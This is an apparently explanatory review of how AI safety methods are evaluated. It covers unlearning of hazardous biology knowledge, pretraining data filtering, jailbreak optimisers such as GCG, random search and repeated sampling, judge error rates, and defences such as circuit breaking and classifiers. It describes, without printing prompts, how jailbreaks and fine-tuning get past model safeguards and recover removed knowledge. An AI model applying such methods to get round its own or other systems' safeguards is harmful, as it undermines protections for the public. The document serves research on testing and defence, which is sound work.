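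The researchers limited the refusal training to the WMDP topics and mixed in harmless questions, so that DPO was trained for the same task as the other two methods. They also counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would have refused to reply, so DPO couldn't get a low score just by refusing.

| Accuracy (%) | Original model | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
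| WMDP biology | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| WMDP biology, read from the most revealing layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 57.1 | 52.1 | 49.7 |

On the standard WMDP test, refusal training did slightly better than both unlearning methods. Łucki and colleagues then tested each safeguard with methods adjusted to it, which is called an adaptive evaluation. They recovered much of the knowledge from all three models, and practically all of it from the RMU model. None of the methods had removed the knowledge from the weights.

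This is strong evidence against the claim that unlearning erases knowledge, but weaker evidence against using unlearning in a product. Łucki and colleagues had full access to the weights, and they acknowledge that RMU is claimed to protect only against people without that access.

RMU still had two advantages over DPO. It lost only 1 point on MMLU, while DPO lost more than 8. It also left less of the knowledge readable inside the model. When the researchers translated each layer's activations into an answer, the best layer was right 48.2% of the time in the DPO model but only 31.8% in the RMU model.

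RMU's advantage on MMLU is less certain than it looks in the table. RMU's inventors tuned and published the version tested here, while Łucki and colleagues trained the NPO and DPO models themselves. DPO might have kept more general ability if it had been tuned as carefully. The test with "SARS-CoV-2" also shows that RMU easily loses the ability it appears to keep, although nobody has reported the same test for this DPO model.

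Łucki and colleagues left out ECO, a filter, because it does not change the weights and so does not meet their definition of unlearning. That makes sense for a study of what remains in the weights, but a developer who never releases the weights cannot learn from the study whether a filter would have been enough.

### How tuning changes the ranking

Unlearning methods are unusually hard to tune. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, found that small changes in settings can greatly affect performance, and that the best settings for one model or dataset often fail on another. The training loss is a poor guide to tuning, since in their main example it moved steadily in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse.

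Using the same training settings for every method can therefore produce almost any ranking, depending on the settings chosen. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, showed this with models that process both images and text. They compared RMU with *KL minimisation*, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on the retain set. The score was average accuracy on retained concepts minus average accuracy on forgotten ones, measured with new images and rephrased questions. On the model LLaVA, RMU scored clearly higher at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL minimisation seemed not to work at all, but KL minimisation scored much higher than RMU when the rate was raised to 0.00005.

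Chew and colleagues then searched for good settings separately for each of nine methods. Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL, behind another older method, SCRUB. But gradient difference also reduced LLaVA's accuracy on concepts it was supposed to retain, from 72% to 48% on multiple-choice questions with images.

Part of gradient difference's lead on LLaVA comes from learning, because it trains directly on the retain questions. Its accuracy on text-only fill-in-the-blank questions about retained concepts rose from 66% to 88%. The score counts this gain as retention, although the original model never had the added accuracy. If each retention result is capped at the original model's level, gradient difference's overall score falls from about 61 to 49, still ahead of the next method at about 32.

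The search may also have been too narrow. Eight of the nine methods have a learning rate, and the search chose the highest rate available for five of them on LLaVA and six on Qwen3-VL. Higher rates might have worked better, especially for KL minimisation. On Qwen3-VL, the highest rate available for this method was 0.00002, and the model forgot almost nothing, whereas on LLaVA the search had chosen 0.00005. The method's seventh place on Qwen3-VL is probably due more to the search than to the method itself.

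Even with equal tuning budgets, the ranking of methods depends on what the score includes. Dorna and colleagues gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU and scored the methods on forgetting, general usefulness and privacy. Privacy here means that an outsider cannot distinguish the model from one that was never trained on the forgotten data. The table shows five of the methods. SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not use the original model as a reference.

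| Method | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.009 | 0.87 |

Gradient difference ranked last of the eight methods when the score included privacy and first when it didn't. It suppresses the forgotten answers so strongly that the suppression is noticeable. A model retrained without the forget set, which is the ideal outcome, had a forgetting score of 0.31, compared with 0.97 for gradient difference. The score without privacy therefore rewards methods for suppressing answers far more than retraining would.

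That would be a serious fault if someone had asked for their personal data to be deleted. It matters less for hazardous knowledge, where a developer mainly wants the answers to be unavailable. The second column is more relevant for that purpose, and it shows training towards "I don't know" beating both NPO and RMU. But the test used invented authors and a model with only 1 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to weapons knowledge in larger models.

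The choice of settings also put gradient difference at a disadvantage in the first column. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and usefulness alone, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They tuned gradient difference to forget as much as possible, but the score they ranked it on penalises forgetting that much.

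### Comparing retention at equal forgetting

Most unlearning methods have a setting that trades retention for forgetting, so a method can retain more than its rival simply because it has forgotten less. Xiao and colleagues therefore adjust the weights on the two goals until the methods forget about equally, and only then compare retention.

The paper's own method, SAGO, changes how training combines forgetting and retention. For each weight, it uses the forgetting update if that points in the same direction as the retention update, and the retention update otherwise. Adding SAGO to NPO with a retain term raised MMLU accuracy from 38.2% to 56.0%, while accuracy on WMDP biology barely changed, from 30.5% to 30.0%. Weaker forgetting therefore can't explain the gain. The loss was otherwise the same, so the comparison also serves as an ablation.

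SAGO's lead over RMU is harder to interpret. In the same experiments, RMU scored 28.0% on WMDP biology and 50.1% on MMLU, while the best version of SAGO scored 28.2% and 57.4%, a 7-point gain on MMLU at nearly equal forgetting. But the published RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested, built from the same Zephyr model, scored 29.9% and 57.1%. The two studies' MMLU figures are not exactly comparable, since the original model scored 59.8% in one and 58.1% in the other. Still, it seems that RMU can keep nearly all of the model's general ability if it forgets slightly less.

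Near the 25% floor, a 2-point difference in forgetting may come with a much larger difference in retention, so matching the methods at a single level of forgetting can mislead. Plotting MMLU accuracy against WMDP accuracy for each method, over a range of settings, would show whether SAGO's advantage over RMU exists only at the most extreme levels of forgetting.

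## Intervening after the fact: unlearning and pretraining data filtering

The natural reference point for unlearning is a model that never trained on the forget set. Testing it shows how a model without the knowledge scores, and how much further training such a model needs to learn the subject. If an unlearned model relearns the subject with much less training, it must have kept some of the knowledge.

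Most papers on unlearning hazardous knowledge did not compare their results with a model trained without that knowledge, because this means pretraining a second model. Pretraining each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 H100 chips, and the contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. RMU needs only a few hundred steps on a finished model. On TOFU, the comparison requires only repeating a short fine-tuning run without some of the invented authors, but the results are weak evidence about knowledge a model picks up over months of training on web text.

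### Filtering biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. They pretrained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on dual-use biology. To build the filter, they used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses", from papers on the subject. Any document with at least two of these terms went to a trained classifier, which decided whether to remove it. The whole pipeline added 0.83% to the training compute.

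The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged, about 8% of the web documents. In a test, the list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. This filter did little harm to the model's general abilities, as measured by an MMLU score of 43.2%, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model.

The filtered models' WMDP scores are also easy to misread. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, far more than random guessing would. On the full set of questions, the strictly filtered model scored 40% and the unfiltered one 53%. O'Brien and colleagues then tried a format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, which makes such tricks harder. The filtered model scored 24%, no better than guessing, and the unfiltered one scored 36%.

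It therefore seems that a model can be ignorant of the subject and still score about 40% on the standard test. The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested scored 30%. It was a different model from the filtered one, and the filter may have missed some documents, but a score that far below 40% probably means that RMU damaged the model's ability to handle such questions at all. That would fit with how it collapsed on ordinary questions containing "SARS-CoV-2".

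The researchers used *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, as a baseline, both with and without an extra stage of adversarial training. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse in the other format, so an evaluation without attacks would have found the two methods about equal.

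The difference appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on papers about the removed subject. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the post-training baselines withstood. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is the most convincing result in the paper because harmless text can't teach hazardous biology, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge.

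Filtering has clear limits as a safeguard:

- A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied the abstract of the relevant paper, filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence survived fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.
- A developer can't apply it to a finished model without pretraining again.
- It seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Another group's model, trained on data without toxic and harmful text, was only slightly harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour, and easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

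The resistance is also modest in absolute terms, since the full attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but argue that good training data would be harder to obtain.

### Filtering as the method to beat

Later researchers treated document filtering as a baseline and tried to improve on it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They removed medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Many other documents contained a few medical tokens that a document filter would miss. In the stronger version of their method, they replaced each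 medical token with a placeholder.

They compared the two filters over a range of thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology, which the model was supposed to keep.

Rathi and Radford also measure the effect in compute, dividing the compute the filtered model used by their estimate of what an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly. For the largest models, the ratio was over 7,000 with token filtering and about 30 with document filtering. The first figure should be read with some caution because it seems to rely on extending the trend below the smallest model. Compute rises roughly with the square of model size in their set-up, so their smallest and largest models differ in compute by a factor of only about 900.

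Their comparison with RMU is weaker. The largest RMU model regained the unfiltered model's medical loss with 13 times fewer fine-tuning tokens than the token-filtered model, but only 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered one. The researchers tuned the attack separately for each model size but used one RMU setting throughout. A better setting might well close the 1.5-fold gap, though probably not the 13-fold one.

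Filters also make mistakes, and a hazardous document that slips through teaches the model as much as any other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, proposed *selective gradient masking* to limit the damage. It reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject:

1. Text labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved part.
2. Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved part switched off.
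3. Unlabelled text trains the whole model as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

Once the reserved part starts to specialise, hazardous text that the labels missed mostly updates that part too. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, the labels missed 144 million tokens of Spanish, but the final model learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from about 1 million. However, the researchers chose the missed stories at random, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of document repeatedly.

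They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where the label errors were real. One filter removed only the biology articles, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking only matched the strict filter in resistance to relearning. Retraining to the unfiltered model's loss on biology took 92 million tokens of biology after either method, compared with 85 million after the first filter and 13 million after RMU.

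Masking preserved more of the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine, than strict filtering did. Shilov and colleagues measure each loss by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same performance. On neighbouring subjects, masking was equivalent to losing 38% of the compute and strict filtering to losing 67%. On general knowledge, masking was equivalent to losing 5% (the paper also gives 6%), while the two filtered models came out 10% and 15% ahead of the unfiltered model because they had spent the freed compute on other subjects. A developer choosing between masking and filtering should therefore count masking's penalty on general knowledge as about 14–17%, not 5%.

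In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained on filtered text and, after every 50 steps, took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the documents they had removed. The pretraining steps in between repair most of the damage that gradient ascent does to the model's other knowledge. The table gives results for their largest models, which have about 1 billion parameters. The losses are changes from the unfiltered model, and lower is better in the two middle columns.

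| Method | General text loss | Loss on biology questions | Medical tokens needed to regain the unfiltered model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

Suppression took 20 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering and 9 times as many as token filtering. General damage to the model can't explain this, because suppression harmed performance on general text and biology less than token filtering or RMU did. A model that has never seen the data is thus the right target for unlearning, but it isn't the most resistant a model can be, since training can apparently make a subject even harder to learn.

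The lead over token filtering depends on the measure, though. It is based on when each model's loss on medical papers crosses a threshold. On medical exam questions and similar tasks, the two models had converged by the end of a longer attack. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining tokens.

It is less clear that the timing of the suppression causes the gain, because the comparison with RMU changes both the timing and the algorithm. Another experiment changed only when suppression started, keeping the number of suppression steps the same and adjusting their strength to match general loss. In models with 521 million parameters, starting 60% of the way through pretraining gave 16.0 times the resistance of filtering, and starting at the beginning gave 13.5 times. The early start did less harm to biology performance,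 but it was not what made the model resistant. Running gradient ascent on a finished filtered model would show whether suppression has to happen during pretraining.

### Why the figures cannot be lined up

| Study | Largest model | Subject removed | Reported resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Dual-use biology | Resisted an attack of 300 million tokens, judged by accuracy on questions |
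| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as RMU to regain the unfiltered model's loss |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens to regain the unfiltered model's loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens to regain the unfiltered model's loss |

Differences in set-up could explain nearly all of why masking appears 44 times as resistant as suppression in the last column. Plain document filtering, the baseline in both studies, took 85–92 million tokens to undo in the masking study and 0.10 million in the suppression study, a difference of more than 800-fold.

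A likely reason is the text used in the attack. Shilov and colleagues pretrained, attacked and tested their models on Wikipedia, so to match the unfiltered model, a filtered model had to learn roughly what the unfiltered one had learned from the same kind of article. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on educational web pages but attacked and tested with medical papers. Their unfiltered model had no special training on that style of writing, so a filtered model could probably close much of the gap by learning the style, without learning much medicine.

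The 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are the length of the attack, while the other figures are the points at which a model recovered. A model's loss on a body of text can also return to its earlier level well before the model can answer hard questions about that text, or well after.

Ratios within one study are more reliable because the methods share a set-up, but they don't transfer well to other studies either. Document filtering was 1.5 times as resistant as RMU in one of these studies and about 7 times as resistant in another. The most direct solution would be to test masking, token filtering and suppression on the same data with the same attack. Glarou and Jaggi did this for token filtering but left masking to future work.

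### Counting the cost

The 0.83% figure for the extra compute that filtering takes applies to a developer who is about to pretrain a model anyway. A developer with a finished model has to repeat the whole run, which takes about 120 times as much compute. A paper that compares filtering with unlearning should give both figures, since unlearning is mostly of interest to developers who already have a model.

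The difference in compute also matters for tuning. In the Wikipedia study, RMU processed about 1,000 passages of biology, while pretraining processed about 5 million passages. Even allowing for the other text RMU needs, the compute for one pretraining run would cover more than a thousand attempts at RMU, but the paper reports only one setting. A comparison at equal compute would use some of that difference to tune RMU. Tuning might not help much, since post-training safeguards are so easy to undo, but the published comparisons don't rule out that it would.

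These methods have drawbacks besides extra computation. Glarou and Jaggi estimate that suppression adds about 2% to training compute, but it also needs a third to a half more memory for the model and its optimiser. Masking reduces general ability somewhat, and Shilov and colleagues sensibly convert that loss into compute so that it can be added to the total. Filtering is also less flexible than RMU, because a developer has to decide on it before training but can try RMU on the finished model if a new hazard comes to light. Rathi and Radford found that starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, so filtering only the last part of the data is a poor way to save money.

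A developer can combine filtering with post-training methods. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, which made them more resistant to examples in the prompt and to attacks on the activations. For a developer who already filters, the useful test of a post-training method is how much it adds to a filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi's table has one such result, in which adding RMU increased the number of tokens needed for relearning by about half, from 0.10 to 0.15 million.

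## Unequal search budgets: jailbreak optimisers and random search

An attacker who cannot retrain a model can still look for a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have built many programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. Papers on these methods usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the method gets a harmful answer. They often compare this rate between two methods that had different numbers of tries, amounts of computation or judges of success. A method can then look strong because it searched for longer. Short searches can also make a model look safe.

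### Success as a function of tries

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Therefore

P(at least one success in *k* tries) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

| Tries | 1% chance per try | 2% chance per try | 4% chance per try |
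|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 34% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 87% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% | 98% |

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison that gave two jailbreak methods unequal numbers of tries. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG improves a prompt step by step using the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. Generation Exploitation keeps the request the same and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It drew 392 answers per request and kept the most harmful-looking one, while GCG got a single answer from its final prompt. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try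 gives a 98% chance of at least one success. A fairer test would also have judged answers to 392 of the 500 prompts that GCG produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 answers from each of the 49 settings, using Llama 2 models and the same 100 requests. The success rate for a single answer stayed around 20% at nearly every setting and was not especially high at any. The rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random, because requests that had almost no chance of success at less random settings now had a small one, which added up over 49 tries. The gain therefore came from combining random settings with many tries.

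Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B with 50 requests. An attack that puts the request inside a story scored 32% with one answer per request, and one that keeps rewording the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers. When both were limited to five answers per request, the story attack scored 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The new limit also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

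The formula holds for one request at a time, so a reader can't use it to convert a paper's average single-try rate into a rate for 50 tries. If every request in the story attack had a 32% chance per try, five tries should have succeeded on 85% of them, but the actual figure was 66%. Requests probably differ in difficulty, and repetition adds little for those that nearly always succeed or almost never do.

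### Three simple comparators

Three simple methods make useful baselines for an elaborate optimiser:

- Random search makes random changes to a prompt and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying.
- Repeated sampling, or best-of-N, collects many answers to the same request, sometimes with small random variations in its wording, and counts any harmful one as a success.
- Prefilling fixes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue from there.

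In 2024, researchers reported that these methods often rivalled or beat much more complicated ones. Later evaluations support this for random search and repeated sampling, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per request, with a baseline that submitted the unchanged request once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline scored 31%, the best method scored 88%, and most methods scored below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the baseline 50 tries per request, with highly random sampling, it scored 83%.

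The 83% probably overstates the harm. The two studies used different judges, and very random settings produce more incoherent text, which judges can misread. Some of the 160 requests were barely harmful, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. But the 17 methods faced the same requests and also had many tries, so these faults probably inflated their scores too.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at an ordinary setting. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when they tried each of 50 unchanged requests once. When they tried each request 100 times, their strictest judge counted a success on 50% of the requests. The best of the eight attacks they tested on this model scored 30% with the same judge, but those attacks had between 1 and 25 answers per request, so the comparison doesn't establish that repetition is the better attack. The results do show that a single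 plain try is too weak a baseline for a method that gets many, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving unchanged requests the same number of answers as the attack.

### Judges that overstate success

Researchers can't read every answer, so a program usually judges whether an attack succeeded. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine such judges with people's ratings of 1,361 answers. Scores ran from 0 for harmless to 1 for fully harmful. The table shows six of the judges. Its last column shows how closely each judge's ranking of 17 jailbreak methods matched people's ranking, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order.

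| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the answer is a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, scored by written criteria | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The two judges that checked only for refusals did worst. A response can be useless without being a refusal, and Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks make this more likely. They applied 37 jailbreaks to a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on harmless exam questions. A judge that counts non-refusals therefore gives its highest scores to some of the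 least useful jailbreaks.

StrongREJECT is the team's own judge, but it also performed well in an independent comparison, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). Six judging methods in that study used the same language model but differed substantially in how well they agreed with people, so knowing which model did the judging is not enough to compare two results.

Repeated sampling gives a judge more chances to report a false success, just as it gives an attacker more chances to succeed. With independent errors, a judge that wrongly reports success on 1% of failed tries will report at least one false success on about 63% of requests after 100 tries at each, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, checked six judges against 2,000 hand-labelled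 answers and found false-positive rates of 3% to 10%. The judge they chose had a rate of 4%, which under the same assumption would produce at least one false success on about a third of requests after ten tries.

Errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a judge that misclassifies one rambling answer will probably misclassify others like it and handle plain refusals correctly. The test with 100 tries gives a better idea of the real effect. The measured success rate was 100% of requests with a search for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with the strictest judge. One of the researchers read the answers and estimated about 42%. That check was informal, but it suggests that more than half of the successes from the phrase search were false.

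Judge errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an attack truly succeeds on a share α of requests, and the judge recognises a share *t* of the successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of the failures. With one try per request, the expected result is

measured rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α)

Suppose two models are both truly broken on half of the requests. If *t* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3 for the first model's answers, that model's measured rate is 60%. If *t* is 0.76 and *f* is 0.16 for the second model's answers, its measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so reporting its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting error rates separately for each model and attack.

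### Noise from everything else

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (March 2025), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues traced further differences to small software choices. They ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable versions of the chat format, numerical precision and filter for unusable tokens. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) it was 47%. In a separate comparison of over five million answers, two popular judges differed by up to 25% on particular attacks.

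Boreiko and colleagues had reported a 10% success rate for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B. Beyer and colleagues' figure is probably higher partly because they judged an answer at every step of the search and counted any success. The two groups also used different system prompts. Both figures could be right, but whether a new attack that scored 50% looked excellent or poor would depend on which one it was compared with.

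Many papers also test too few requests to detect modest differences. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and some papers use only 40 or 50 requests. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests are cheap, let poorly funded groups try out ideas, and can be enough when the effect is large. They also accept that a perfect judge may not exist and that other fields have advanced with flawed metrics. These are good reasons to publish small studies, but a ten-point lead on 50 requests is still uninformative.

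### Comparing attacks at equal compute

Researchers who attack image classifiers can give every method the same limit on how far it may change the pixels. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) points out that language has no natural equivalent, since an attacker can usually write almost anything. The software it introduces therefore records how many times an attack runs the model, how long it takes, and how many arithmetic operations it performs. An attack that takes little effort by one measure can take a lot by another. With its usual settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the model to produce one prompt for each request, but it may need only one answer from the target.

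Boreiko and colleagues tested five methods on ten open models, using 300 requests, one judge and one safety-focused system prompt. They counted the operations each method used, and ruled out prefilling because an ordinary chat user can't do it. Random search succeeded on 89% of requests on average, GCG on 28%, and the other three methods on 10% to 22%. Random search also needed the least computation for its results. It stayed well ahead when the researchers added a filter for unnatural text and adapted every method to it.

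This is strong evidence that the random-search attack as a whole works better than GCG, but weak evidence that random changes work better than gradients. The attack also puts the request inside a hand-written template, which GCG does not have, and the count of operations leaves out the effort of writing it. An ablation would give GCG the same template or remove it from random search.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plotted success against computation for GCG, PAIR (in which a language model rewrites the prompt) and a set of fixed templates. To succeed on half of the requests to Qwen2.5 7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR 39 trillion and the templates 23 trillion. After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 73% of requests, PAIR on 97% and the templates on 94%.

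Ten steps is a severe limit for GCG, which normally runs for 500, so the 73% doesn't show how well it could do with more. But papers that run GCG for the default 500 steps can overstate the computation it needs, since Beyer and colleagues found that it often succeeds much earlier. Plotting success against computation avoids both problems, provided that the curve extends far enough for each method to level off.

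### Where gradients still help

The clearest advantage for gradients is on classifiers such as spam filters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) added a few tokens to each text to make a model mislabel it. They used GCG, a second search method, and a baseline that drew new random tokens on every try. The correct label is known, so no judge can inflate the result. In a post on the same project, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the research group FAR.AI calls random tokens a significantly weaker attack than GCG.

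This is consistent with the results for random search, because random search keeps the changes that help and builds on them, while the random-token baseline starts again each time without using the results of earlier attempts. Together, the results suggest that feedback from the model matters a great deal, and that gradients are one way to get it.

Gradient-based search can also reveal a weakness that attacks using less compute miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra safety training. The training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% and that of the templates from 86% to 83%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers suggest that the training covered attacks in natural language and left the model vulnerable to the odd strings that GCG finds. An evaluation without GCG would have shown only an improvement. However, the templates still succeeded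 more often than GCG against the version with extra training, and they needed about an eighth as much compute to reach a 50% success rate.

### What a robustness figure can support

A developer who tests a model with a weak search will overestimate its robustness. In the tests by Boreiko and colleagues, random search succeeded on 95% of requests to Llama 3 8B, GCG on 9% and PAIR on 2%. A developer who used only GCG and PAIR would have concluded that the model withstood more than 90% of attacks.

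Attackers can also switch methods. The best single jailbreak that Souly and colleagues tested scored about 0.74 out of 1 on each of three models, including GPT-4o. When they took the highest score from the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average rose to between 0.95 and 0.99. Taking the highest of 37 scores also favours answers that the judge scored too high by mistake, but this judge scored harmless answers only 0.04 on average, so such errors probably explain only a small part of the rise.

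Even a strong attack, if run at a single budget, gives only one point on the curve of attack success against computation. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, including against models trained to resist the attack. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained an advantage, although it shrank as models grew. A developer should therefore report success at several budgets and state the largest one tested.

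How large that budget should be depends on how people can use the model. A company that runs its own service can limit repeated requests and may notice someone sending hundreds of near-identical ones. Success within ten tries could be a reasonable measure if the company enforces such a limit. Once anyone can download the weights, nobody can enforce a limit, so the developer has to assume that attackers will search for much longer than the evaluators did.

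## Testing on outdated attacks: jailbreak defences, filters and plain fine-tuning

An attacker who knows what protects a model can adjust a jailbreak to get past it, but many researchers test a new defence only on attacks that existed before they built it. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, points out that most safety benchmarks also work this way. Testing on old attacks makes nearly every defence look good. It can also rank defences in the wrong order, because some simple filters stop every old attack but no new ones.

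### How the defences work

A prompt that gets past refusal training can still draw out a harmful answer. Circuit breaking tries to disable the activations that produce such answers. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train LoRA adapters with a loss in two parts:

*L* = *c*₁ E_H[max(0, cos(*h*(*x*), *h*₀(*x*)))] + *c*₂ E_R[‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖]

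The activations *h*(*x*) and *h*₀(*x*) are defined as in the loss for the unlearning method RMU. E_H is an average over harmful answers and E_R an average over harmless conversations. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss term for harmful answers turns each activation until it is perpendicular to its old direction, and then stops. For example, an activation of (3, 4) could become (4, −3). The term for harmless conversations works much like RMU's second term. During training, *c*₁ falls to half its starting value, while *c*₂ rises from zero to that same value.

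Another defence, adversarial training, trains the model on attacks. R2D2, for example, learned from prompts that GCG generated during training, which takes a lot of compute. *Latent adversarial training* avoids the search for prompts. As *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains, it disturbs the model's activations directly, at a middle layer, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. A targeted version chooses disturbances that push the model towards a particular harmful behaviour.

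*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) added targeted latent adversarial training to refusal training and a simpler kind of adversarial training. On Llama 2 7B, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. It was also more robust on average than the same combination without latent training, so latent training contributed to the gain. The full combination needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours, so the size of the compute saving depends heavily on the unit.

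Developers can also leave the model unchanged and screen its prompts and answers with classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic trained two classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and prohibited content. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. The input classifier checks the prompt and blocks attempts to get round the output classifier.

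### Two error rates

A defence can fail by letting a harmful answer through or by refusing a harmless request. If a paper reports only harmful answers, a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score.

Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score and blocks requests that score above a threshold. Harmless requests' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Attack scores have the same spread but a mean of 2.

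| Threshold | Attacks let through | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |

A paper could use this filter at a threshold of 2 as the baseline, run it again at a threshold of 1 under a new name, and report that the new defence cut attack success from 50% to 16%. The filter's AUROC is 0.92 in both cases. If a service receives a million requests and one in a thousand is an attack, lowering the threshold stops 341 more attacks but refuses about 136,000 more harmless requests. A fair comparison measures attack success with both defences set to refuse the same share of harmless requests.

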